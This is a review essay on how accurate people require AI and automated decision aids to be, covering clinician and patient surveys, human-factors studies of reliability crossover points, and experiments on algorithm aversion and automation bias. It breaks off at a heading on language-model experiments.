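These dermatologists required higher accuracy from an AI that advises an expert than from one that helps a non-specialist, even though an expert is more likely to catch the AI's mistakes. They may have compared the AI with whoever would otherwise examine the mole, and a dermatologist might see little reason to consult an AI that is only as good as the average specialist.

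Even so, if their answers are taken literally, about half of them would turn down a diagnostic aid as accurate as most of their colleagues. This standard is probably too strict, because a second opinion from an equally good reader can be valuable if the two readers make different mistakes, which is why doctors ask each other for advice.

Dermatologists may have become less demanding. In the 2019 survey, 63% of the 97 dermatologists wanted a diagnostic aid to be at least as good as the best specialist, compared with 52% in 2024. The samples are small, so the difference could be due to chance.

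French cardiologists required less accuracy than the Australian respondents. For *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, Bouali, Domart and colleagues (2026) surveyed 756 professionals, including 440 cardiologists, between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the cardiologists, 48% would accept an AI comparable to the average clinician, 28% wanted expert level and 7% wanted an AI that surpasses experts, compared with 21% of nurses, technicians and other allied health staff. Wording may partly explain the gap between France and Australia, since "expert level" is an easier standard than "the best dermatologist". The French survey also recruited partly through social media and congresses, and its respondents had a median age of 37.

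### Accuracy weighed against other features

People asked only about accuracy have no reason to accept less of it. Conjoint analysis avoids this problem by describing services that differ in several features and asking respondents to choose between them or rank them. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature contributed to the choices.

*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026) used this method to survey newsletter readers of the Macular Society, a British charity for people with a disease of the central retina. In each imaginary service, a human or an AI read the patient's eye scans, and a human, an AI or nobody checked the first reading. The services had error rates of 5%, 10% or 20% and gave results in one, two or four days. In mid-2024, 181 people ranked 13 such services. The error rate accounted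 for 34.4% of the weight in their rankings, the second check for 33.6%, speed for 21.1% and the choice between a human and an AI as first reader for 10.9%.

The model also scores each feature, and the totals show which trade-offs the average respondent would make. A service with a 20% error rate and a human checker scores about −0.03 on these two features, while one with a 5% error rate and no checker scores about −0.79. The average respondent therefore preferred the human-checked service, even though its error rate was four times as high. This is a sensible choice if the stated rate refers to the first reading, before the check, because a good checker would leave fewer than 5% of cases wrong. Respondents liked an AI checker almost as much as a human one.

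The scores show no sharp cutoff for error rates between 5% and 20%. Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% added 1.0 to a service's score, and halving it again to 5% added 0.8. Getting the result in one day instead of four added 0.5, so the average respondent would not have accepted a rise in errors from 5% to 10% to get the result three days sooner.

These respondents were unusual patients. The newsletter has 82,000 subscribers, but only 374 people started the survey, and about half of them did not finish it. Several said the ranking was too difficult. In written comments, many wanted a human to make the final decision, but the average rankings hardly reflect this preference.

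In Denmark, accuracy seemed to matter much less. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between three ways of using AI in a hospital. Their choices depended most on whether a physician remained responsible for the decision (46.8% of the weight), followed by whether the AI's decision could be explained (27.3%), whether someone had tested the system for discrimination (14.8%), and how well it performed (6.6%).

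The low figure for performance is partly due to the study's design. In conjoint analysis, a feature's weight depends on the range of options offered. The Danish respondents chose between systems that were as good as a physician, somewhat better or significantly better, and Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including a system worse than a physician would probably have raised the weight of performance. The macular patients, by contrast, faced a fourfold difference in error rates. Both results fit a pattern in which people care a great deal about errors until the AI is about as good as a doctor, and then care more about other things.

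Ploug and colleagues also varied whether hospitals would use the AI only for less severe diseases or for very severe ones too. Disease severity carried 1.5% of the weight, the least of any feature. As in the Swedish study of sore throats, the stakes made little difference to whether people found the AI acceptable, at least when it performed as well as a physician and the other safeguards were available.

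Some patients would not accept an AI reading their scans alone, however accurate it was, so for them there is no error-rate threshold for unchecked delegation. Between July 2024 and April 2025, researchers at Beaumont Hospital in Dublin surveyed 1,041 patients in the radiology department. Silverberg reports in the Radiological Society of North America's *Daily Bulletin* (2025) that 20.4% would accept AI as the sole reader of their scans, even if it was quicker or more accurate, while 67.3% were comfortable with a radiologist and an AI reading them together. Morton reports in *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader* that 67.2% would prefer a radiologist even if the AI were more accurate.

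Patients were more open to the idea in an earlier survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnostics*. Of those surveyed, 94% would endorse an AI that assists the physician, and 41% would consider a stand-alone system if it could distinguish moles from melanoma well. Another 38% opposed a stand-alone system, and most of the rest were unsure.

The Dublin patients seem to contradict the macular patients, who on average hardly cared whether a human or an AI read their scans. One possible explanation is that the Dublin patients could keep their radiologist without giving anything up, while the macular patients had to make a trade-off in every ranking. Another, suggested by the Danish results, is that people may be willing to let a machine read the image as long as a doctor is responsible for the decision.

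### Office work, law and finance

There is much less evidence for ordinary work. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) analyses an online survey of 300 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The survey asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how important it was that AI tools give accurate information or outputs, once for work and once for personal life. Of the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1% called accuracy extremely important at work and 8.8% in personal life. The shares calling it either very or extremely important were 67.0% and 32.9%.

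The difference between work and personal life is large and consistent. Of the 32 people who gave the top answer for only one of the two, 29 gave it for work. But respondents rated how important accuracy was, not how much error they would tolerate, and the survey left "accuracy" undefined. One person who answered "extremely important" might tolerate a 5% error rate and another no errors. The number of missing answers is also puzzling. Besanson and Todeschini report that about 14% of the sample skipped each question, which could exclude at most 28% from the comparison, yet 43% are missing. The data come from September 2024, when respondents were judging much weaker systems than those of late 2026.

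Three-quarters of these respondents did not call accuracy at work extremely important. However, "work" covers tasks as different as writing slogans and running payrolls, and the answers average over whatever tasks people had in mind. Those who relied heavily on AI at work were less likely to set a higher standard there than at home. Perhaps reliance makes people more relaxed about errors, or perhaps they rely on AI mainly for tasks where errors do little harm.

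Surveys of lawyers and accountants seldom measure how accurate they need AI to be. Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 people in law, tax, audit, compliance and related fields for its *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), according to CFOtech. Of these, 47% said that final responsibility for an error in AI-assisted work lies with the individual professional. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) adds that 90% wanted AI to produce reasoning they can explain and defend, and points out that such findings suit the company, which markets its own legal assistant as "Fiduciary-Grade AI". Like the Danish public, these professionals emphasize explanation and responsibility, but their answers don't show whether they would tolerate one wrong citation in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

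The best numerical evidence from finance and public services comes from Germany. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people about algorithms that predict whether a borrower will default, an offender will commit another crime, an applicant will suit a job, or a person will behave healthily. Most respondents underestimated how many errors the algorithms make, and would accept even fewer than they estimated. If people believe that a system errs in 10% of cases when it actually errs in 30%, they may think that asking for 5% is asking for a modest improvement.

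Rebitschek and colleagues found that German respondents were strict with both algorithms and human experts, with no consistent difference in the errors they would accept from each. The sample was about seventy times the size of the Copenhagen one and represented the whole country, so the result is substantial evidence against the idea that people always hold machines to a stricter standard.

### Limits of survey evidence

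None of the surveys that produced a tolerated error rate required respondents to give anything up for greater accuracy. A Swedish adult who demanded that an AI catch every emergency did not have to accept longer waits for care, higher taxes or more false alarms, which usually increase when a system is set to catch the last few emergencies. Conjoint studies do require trade-offs, but only hypothetical ones.

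The human baseline can also influence the answers. Before respondents in Sweden set their limit at 50, they read that nurses refer 66 of every 100 patients who need no referral. Without that information, few people would probably accept false alarms for half of such patients. In Copenhagen, everyone answered the question about humans first, so each person's own answer could serve as a baseline for the AI. Researchers could measure this effect by giving different respondents different human error rates for the same task. If the limits moved with the baseline, the answers would reflect a wish for improvement over humans rather than a fixed tolerance for error.

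Low response rates add uncertainty that inviting more people would not remove. The 122 dermatologists in the 2024 survey were 16.2% of the roughly 750 invited. Of those who replied, 64 (52%) wanted a diagnostic aid to match or beat the best specialist. The share among everyone invited could range from 9%, if all the nonrespondents disagreed, to 92%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but specialists with strong opinions about AI may well have been more likely to reply. The Swedish survey has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its random samples are still an advantage, since *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that earlier studies often relied on volunteers from online panels.

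Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than its individual figures, because the same people answer both questions under the same conditions. Swedish physicians, for example, wanted to cut missed emergencies by two-thirds but unnecessary referrals by only a quarter. That difference is better evidence of their priorities than the 95% figure is of their threshold.

People also use systems that fall short of what they say they require. Of the 122 Australian dermatologists, 53 had used AI for clinical purposes, most of them rarely. Only 10 of the 122 rated the accuracy of AI tools for diagnosing skin cancer as good, and none rated it as excellent, so at least 43 had used AI in clinical work without thinking that such tools were good at diagnosis. In Sweden, just over seven in ten physicians had tried chat-based AI tools, although few respondents reported high trust in AI and few physicians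 used these tools for clinical decisions. Trying a tool or asking it for a second opinion is assistance rather than delegation, so people who do this may still have meant the thresholds they stated. However, their survey answers are a poor guide to whether they will try a tool.

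## Experiments on how reliable an aid must be to help

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured whether people do better or worse with automated aids such as collision warnings and baggage-screening software. They compare people who have an imperfect aid with people who have none. The crossover point is the reliability below which people do worse with the aid than without it.

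An aid can do harm even though its user is free to ignore it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that a person who gave an AI's evidence exactly the weight it deserved would be at least as accurate as either the person or the AI alone. In practice, people fall short of this because alarms interrupt them, checking takes time, and they follow some of the bad advice. The crossover point between harm and help therefore depends on the person and the task as well as the aid.

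### The 70% estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007). The paper gathered 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 20 studies. It defined reliability as the share of events that the aid classified correctly.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes the method, though it gives the number of studies as 16 rather than 20. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored +2 or −2, where one reliability level gave significantly better or worse results than another level that already differed from no aid. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line rose with reliability and crossed zero at 70% (95%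 confidence interval 63% to 77%). Below that point, an aid was more likely to lower performance than to raise it.

Reliability mattered more when participants had a heavy workload. Someone who only has to watch a gauge can read it directly and disregard a false alarm, but a pilot who is also steering has to look away from the flight path to do so. A pilot who relies on the aid will miss what it misses, and one who keeps checking the gauge will steer worse. A reliable aid removes this conflict, so busy people gain more from a good aid and lose more from a poor one. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that busy people may also keep using a poor aid when they would do better to ignore it.

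### The aviation regulator's re-analysis

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Conflict Probe software warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft are likely to come too close. The FAA was considering showing the warnings to the controllers who work the radar screen, but controllers generally thought the software raised too many false alarms. In an analysis for the FAA, Rein and colleagues looked for a minimum accuracy in the research literature and then tested the software against it.

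They kept nine of the earlier studies, dropped those without a usable comparison, and added three, which gave 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They also replaced the significance scores, which depend on how many people took part, with an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. The fitted line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

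The line crosses *d* = 0 at a reliability of 4.64/7.11, or about 65%. At 80% reliability, it predicts an improvement of about one standard deviation.

Rein and colleagues' estimate of the crossover agrees with the earlier 70%, but its uncertainty weakens that support. When they randomly resampled their 34 data points a million times and refitted the line each time, the 95% confidence interval for the crossover ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability also explained only 24% of the variation in effect size. For example, one visual search study found very large benefits from an aid that was 67% reliable, while a study of drone control found slightly worse performance with an aid that was 80% reliable.

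All nine negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, which used similar flight simulations. Without those studies, there would be no crossover to estimate. The experiments are therefore good evidence that imperfect aids often help, but they don't reliably establish any particular cut-off.

### Whether correct silences count

The Conflict Probe passed or failed the 65% test depending on how Rein and colleagues counted its correct silences, the cases in which it rightly gave no warning. They used simulations based on recorded traffic from the Washington and Chicago control centres. A conflict meant that two aircraft came within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. The Washington data also included every pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet. The best results for the improved versions of the software were as follows:

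| | Correct silences counted | Correct silences left out |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 96.4% | 19.2% |
| Washington, with partial credit for near-conflicts | 97.0% | 33.0% |
| Chicago | 94.8% | 24.4% |

The gap comes from whether we count the pairs of aircraft for which the software correctly gives no warning. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs are in conflict. The software warns of nine in time, warns of one too late, raises 36 false alarms and correctly gives no warning for the other 954 pairs. It is right about 963 pairs, or 96.3%, which is close to the Washington figure. If we leave out those 954 pairs, it is right about 9 of the remaining 46, or 19.6%.

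Neither figure is satisfactory. Counting every silence gives the software credit for pairs that no controller would worry about, such as two aircraft 24 miles apart. Software that never gave a warning would then score 99%, higher than the real system. But leaving out every silence ignores the close passes that the software correctly classified as safe. In this example, the software reaches 65% once about 60 of the 954 silences count, so whether it reaches that level depends on which pairs a controller would want it to assess. Rein and colleagues recommended asking controllers.

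The 65% criterion has the same problem, because the 12 studies defined events differently. Some studies reported no correct silences, while in others they made up as much as 95% of events. One aid counted as 95% reliable even though it caught only 40% of what it was supposed to detect.

### Reliance and compliance

A single reliability figure also combines false alarms and misses, which affect people differently. Researchers use "compliance" for a person's readiness to act on an alarm, and "reliance" for their readiness to assume that all is well when the aid is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance because people have to keep checking for themselves.

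In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials, and participants had to press a key when it did. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. One imperfect aid's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses, and participants knew which kind to expect.

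| Aid | False alarms | Misses | Detection score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| 60%, false alarms only | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| 60%, misses only | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The detection score measures how well participants told real failures from normal readings, with zero meaning guesswork. The aid that raised false alarms made people slower and less accurate than having no aid. With the aid that missed failures, neither speed nor accuracy differed significantly from having no aid. When that aid sounded an alarm, participants responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid, so misses had not reduced their compliance.

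False alarms, however, reduced reliance as well as compliance. The aid that raised them never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they kept checking the gauge, and their joystick control worsened. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

Misses can do more harm than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a collision alert that was about 75% reliable. When they changed its errors from an even split between false alarms and misses to four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied less readily but detected conflicts more accurately and flew better. False alarms may have done less harm here than in the gauge experiment because they made up 28% of all alarms in that version, compared with 44% in the gauge experiment.

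*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled later studies of how people respond to such aids. People were more likely to follow an alarm without checking when a larger share of alarms were true, and more likely to trust silence when a larger share of silences were correct. The analysis measured people's behaviour, not how well people and aids performed together, so it does not give a new crossover point. It suggests that buyers should ask for these two shares as well as overall reliability.

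### What 70% does not mean

Both reviews included only experiments in which participants could see all the raw data, the aid had no extra information, and participants knew it could be wrong. The experiments therefore tested how well an aid assists a person. An aid that is right 70% of the time may help someone who looks at the same gauge and overrules some of its errors. If the same aid acted alone, 30% of its decisions would be wrong and nobody would correct them. The crossover point is therefore not a reason to delegate a task to an aid that is 70% reliable.

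A 70% reliable aid may not help an expert. Only one of the 12 studies in the FAA analysis concerned air traffic control, and most used participants who were not experts in the task. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers already perform so well that an aid with 80% or even 90% reliability might worsen their performance.

Later researchers have nevertheless treated the figure as a general rule. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes 70% as the level at which automation becomes useful, and notes that earlier studies of how trust develops used only aids that were 70% to 90% reliable. Because those studies tested no aids below 70%, they cannot show whether the threshold is right. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found that an AI with 70% reliability made people faster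 and more accurate when it explained its verdicts. The researchers were surprised that the benefits were so clear at that level. A more recent model by Wickens and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), includes four influences on how well the person and the aid perform together: the aid's reliability, the difficulty of the problem, how well the user understands the aid, and whether it only diagnoses or also recommends an action.

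### Recent experiments with AI

Whether an AI helps also depends on the user's own accuracy. In a simple model, a person and an AI each give an answer, and the person chooses between the two at random whenever they disagree. If the person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, their joint accuracy is (h + a)/2, so the AI helps only if it is more accurate than the person. An AI that is right 70% of the time would help someone who is right 60% of the time and harm someone who is right 80% of the time.

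*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared seven models, including this "coin flip" model, with the behaviour of people who had a 93% reliable aid. Their performance came closest to the two least efficient models and fell well short of the statistical ideal.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) reports a result close to what the coin flip model predicts. Primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images, first alone and then with advice from a fictitious AI that was right about 18 of them (86%). The participants' accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, the midpoint between 64% and 86%. This one match could be a coincidence, and it does not show that anyone chose at random.

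People can also do much better than the midpoint between their own accuracy and the AI's. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with the help of AI teammates. Alone, people got just over a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Together they got 81.7%, so the AIs helped a great deal despite being well below 70% accurate. At least one AI teammate was right on about three-quarters of the questions, and people could often recognise a good answer they had not thought of.

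An AI can improve its users' accuracy even when it is less accurate than they are. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers became more accurate with help from an AI assistant on a set of claims where the assistant did significantly worse than they did. Its search results and quotations from websites could still be useful when its verdict was wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that a less accurate AI can also lead to better joint decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence scores better indicate when it is right.

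Few of the recent experiments vary accuracy directly. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had students sort shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right 50% of the time (no better than chance), or no aid. The 50% aid slowed people down in the first experiment but did not significantly reduce their accuracy in the second. The shapes were in plain view and participants had no other task, so they could easily disregard bad advice.

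Dell'Acqua's field experiment tested higher accuracy levels. According to Harvard's D3 institute, 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, either without AI or with one that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the 85% AI overruled it often enough to bring accuracy down to 74%, while those with the 75% AI matched its accuracy. The 85% AI therefore led to no better decisions than the 75% AI. Dell'Acqua attributes this to recruiters paying less attention when the AI was better, but Collins argues that they intervened too much.

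None of these experiments tested enough accuracy levels against an unaided group to find the accuracy at which an aid starts to help, and together they don't support a general threshold near 70%. In a simulation by Tajima (2026), *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, inexperienced nurses on complex tasks would need an AI that is 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%, a limit Tajima chose. That figure is not the accuracy at which nurses do better with the AI than alone. The simulation's data on how far people follow an AI came from members of the public predicting the outcomes of speed dates.

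For decisions about delegation, it is often more useful to compare the team with the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, found that on average the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than the more accurate of the two when that was the human, and worse when it was the AI. In the ear-infection study, physicians and students gained 11 percentage points from the AI's advice but would have gained another 11 by following it every time. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) describes the same pattern in five earlier face-matching experiments. People improved with a highly accurate algorithm but never matched it, because they overturned its correct decisions and failed to correct its wrong ones.

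## Experiments on how people react to AI errors

People can overturn an AI's correct decisions or let its wrong ones stand, and psychologists have mostly studied these opposite mistakes separately. Algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better, can make people's error-rate thresholds look stricter than the stakes justify. Automation bias, the tendency to check too little, can make those thresholds look too loose.

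### Losing confidence after seeing errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 people played the role of an admissions officer and predicted the percentile at which real business-school students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Participants then bet on either their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, and earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

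Before participants chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or their own, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own errors, which were larger on average than the model's, did not significantly discourage people from betting on themselves. Betting on the model would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves.

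The result held when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain it. It also held when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where people's average error was nearly twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of participants who saw both the model and a person make forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

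The effect was much smaller in the airline task. The test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model in the first admissions experiment, but only 0.12 to 0.15 in the two airline experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the second airline experiment, with 1,036 people, as a direct replication because some earlier studies had given weaker results. Some participants in this replication expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would. Of these, 63% of those who had not seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Perhaps people forgive errors more readily when the model is much more accurate than human forecasters, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

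One possible cause is that people expect too much at the start. In the larger airline experiment, participants estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right:

| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither forecast | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Estimate by people who had seen both | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual result | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Experience roughly halved the number of exact answers people expected from the model and from themselves, so by this measure they were about as hard on themselves as on the model. They still expected nearly twice as many exact answers from the model as from themselves, so a wish for perfect forecasts cannot explain why so many bet on their own.

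Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If so, a person might stop making an error that a fixed model would keep repeating. This was little reason to prefer a person in the experiment, because participants received no feedback to learn from during the paid round, though it would be a sensible reason to prefer a trainee to a fixed formula over several years.

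### Allowing small adjustments

People are more likely to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them instead of their own. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

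A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. Without adjustments, 47% chose the model. With adjustments of up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Even perfect use of a 2-percentile adjustment could cut an average error of 17.5 percentiles only to about 15.5, and participants moved the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. Someone who inferred participants' thresholds from these choices would conclude that they tolerated far more error in the adjustable model, although its errors were almost the same.

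Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who had been free to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again. An employer could overcome unreasonable resistance to a good system by letting staff make small changes to its output. This could also make staff comfortable with a bad system, since the chance to make small changes reassures people without removing large errors.

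### Preference for algorithms before errors appear

When people have no evidence that an algorithm makes errors, they often prefer its advice to advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had people make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person's estimate moved towards the advice. For example, if someone guessed that a man in a photograph weighed 143 pounds, received advice of 163 and changed their estimate to 152, they moved 45% of the way.

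| Task | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Advice labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Chart position of songs | 37% | 21% |
| Whether one person would be attracted to another | 38% | 26% |

Academic researchers who saw the materials for the attraction task predicted the opposite. Another experiment reused the airline task with participants who had not seen the algorithm make a forecast. Of these participants, 88% bet on the algorithm over another participant and 66% bet on it over themselves. Logg and her co-authors point out that this agrees with the 2015 experiments, in which people who had not seen the model's results either preferred it or were indifferent.

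People can prefer algorithmic advice and still use too little of it. In another test, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, so participants would have done best to adopt it fully. On average, they moved their own estimates about a third of the way toward it. A group of 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which looks like overconfidence rather than a specific dislike of algorithms. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who received the algorithm's advice, because the public relied on it more.

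*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with over 56,000 participants, in which people relied on algorithms more for tasks they saw as objective, such as giving directions, than for subjective ones, such as recommending a partner. In one experiment, which used online advertisements, about 2.1% of viewers clicked on an offer of dating advice from a human and 0.5% on one from an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were similar, at 1.8% for a human and 1.6% for an algorithm. In another experiment, people predicted a stock index with an algorithm's help, and relied on it less after reading that feelings and intuition drive share prices. That difference disappeared when they first read that algorithms could make art and recognise emotions.

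The dating results seem to conflict with Logg's attraction task, where people followed the algorithm more, but the tasks differed. Logg's participants had already received the advice and were estimating a number on a scale about strangers, while the advertisements asked people whom they wanted to consult about their own lives. Clicks also measure interest more than tolerance for error, so the dating results show where people are reluctant to try an algorithm but provide little evidence of how accurate it would have to be.

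### Automation bias and complacency

Once a system is in use and usually right, people tend to check it too little. This reduced monitoring, called complacency, often contributes to both kinds of automation-bias error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a nurse overlooks a deteriorating patient because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

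Human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of the same system. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it chose or carried out actions as well as analysing information. The researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's results, on a scale from −1 to 1. With more automation, people tended to perform better when the system worked (0.51), but worse when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34). They also tended to know less about what was happening when there was more automation (−0.29).

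The losses after a breakdown were greatest when automation went from analysing a situation to choosing the action, plausibly because people who still make the decision have to follow the situation and so are better prepared to take over. Very few experiments tested that step and also measured how people coped with a breakdown, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. An error rate measured during normal operation would not include this drawback of moving from assistance to delegation.

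A breakdown is at least obvious. In ordinary use, a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decide whether each patient needed a CT scan. The first time they had no AI. In the later sessions they saw results from a sham AI, which were correct for 78 patients, missed four cancers and raised eight false alarms. For the 12 patients it got wrong, the five radiologists in the analysis made errors at these rates:

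| | Missed cancers | Unnecessary scans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result to be kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result to be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result to be kept, with boxes marking suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The experiment shows that a reviewer's skill when working alone is a poor guide to how many of an AI's errors they will catch. Without AI, these radiologists missed the four cancers about 3% of the time, but when the AI missed those cancers, they caught between 67% and 79% of them. Correct AI results made the same radiologists more accurate, so the experiment does not show that they were better off without AI.

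The figures for missed cancers are based on only 20 readings per session, and half the patients in the sample had cancer, far more than in ordinary practice. The session without AI always came first. But an earlier mammography study by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, had a similar result. When the software missed a cancer, people using it identified the cancer in 21% of readings, compared with 46% for a separate group working without it.

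Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The radiologists ordered more unnecessary scans after false alarms when they believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file than when they believed it would be deleted. They also missed more cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. A permanent record makes it riskier to disagree with the AI, since a doctor who wrongly overrules it has to explain why. A hospital that wants independent checks should therefore hold reviewers accountable for the patient's outcome rather than for agreeing with the software.

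### When people abandon a system and when they over-trust it

Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether people see the errors, since only errors they notice can lower their confidence. In the admissions experiment, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average, and participants saw the correct answer after every forecast, so they could hardly avoid noticing its errors. The radiologists never learned which AI results were wrong.

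Rare errors are also less likely to turn up while someone is forming an opinion of a system. If an AI errs independently in a share e of cases, the chance that a user meets at least one error in n uses is 1 − (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, about 39% of people who use it 50 times will meet an error. At 0.1%, about 5% will. If users notice only one error in five, fewer than 10% of them will notice an error in 50 uses of a system with a 1% error rate. Most would then judge the system without having noticed any errors, and people who stop checking are even less likely to notice one.

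People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they are looking for them. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that resembled baggage screening, observers missed about 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images and about 30% when they appeared in 1%. Reviewing an AI's output for errors is a similar search, so a reviewer may not catch the same share of errors from a system that is wrong 1% of the time as from one that is wrong half the time.

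However, people do not always stop relying on an aid after seeing it make errors. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students use a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while an aid warned them of people in photographs from a simulated drone. To look at the photographs, the students had to leave the joystick task. The aid was right in 80 of 100 trials, and the students received feedback on their performance after each one. They followed its alarms without checking 29% of the time in the first quarter of the experiment and 54% in the last. When it gave no alarm, they accepted this without checking 44% of the time in the first quarter and 65% in the last.

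Participants in that experiment had a good reason to stop checking. Their joystick scores rose by nearly a third between the first quarter and the last, while their detection scores barely changed. In the forecasting experiments, betting on the model saved no work, because participants had to make their own forecasts either way. Busy people may therefore keep using a system whose errors they have seen, as long as checking would be a bigger burden than the errors.

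The students also differed widely from one another. By the end, 16 of the 41 followed more than 90% of alarms without checking them, and 15 did so for less than 10%. Neither policy was obviously wrong, because the aid's alarms were right 70% of the time, close to the estimated crossover point. An average threshold would describe few of these students, even though they all experienced the same errors at the same rate and received the same feedback.

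### Experiments with language models

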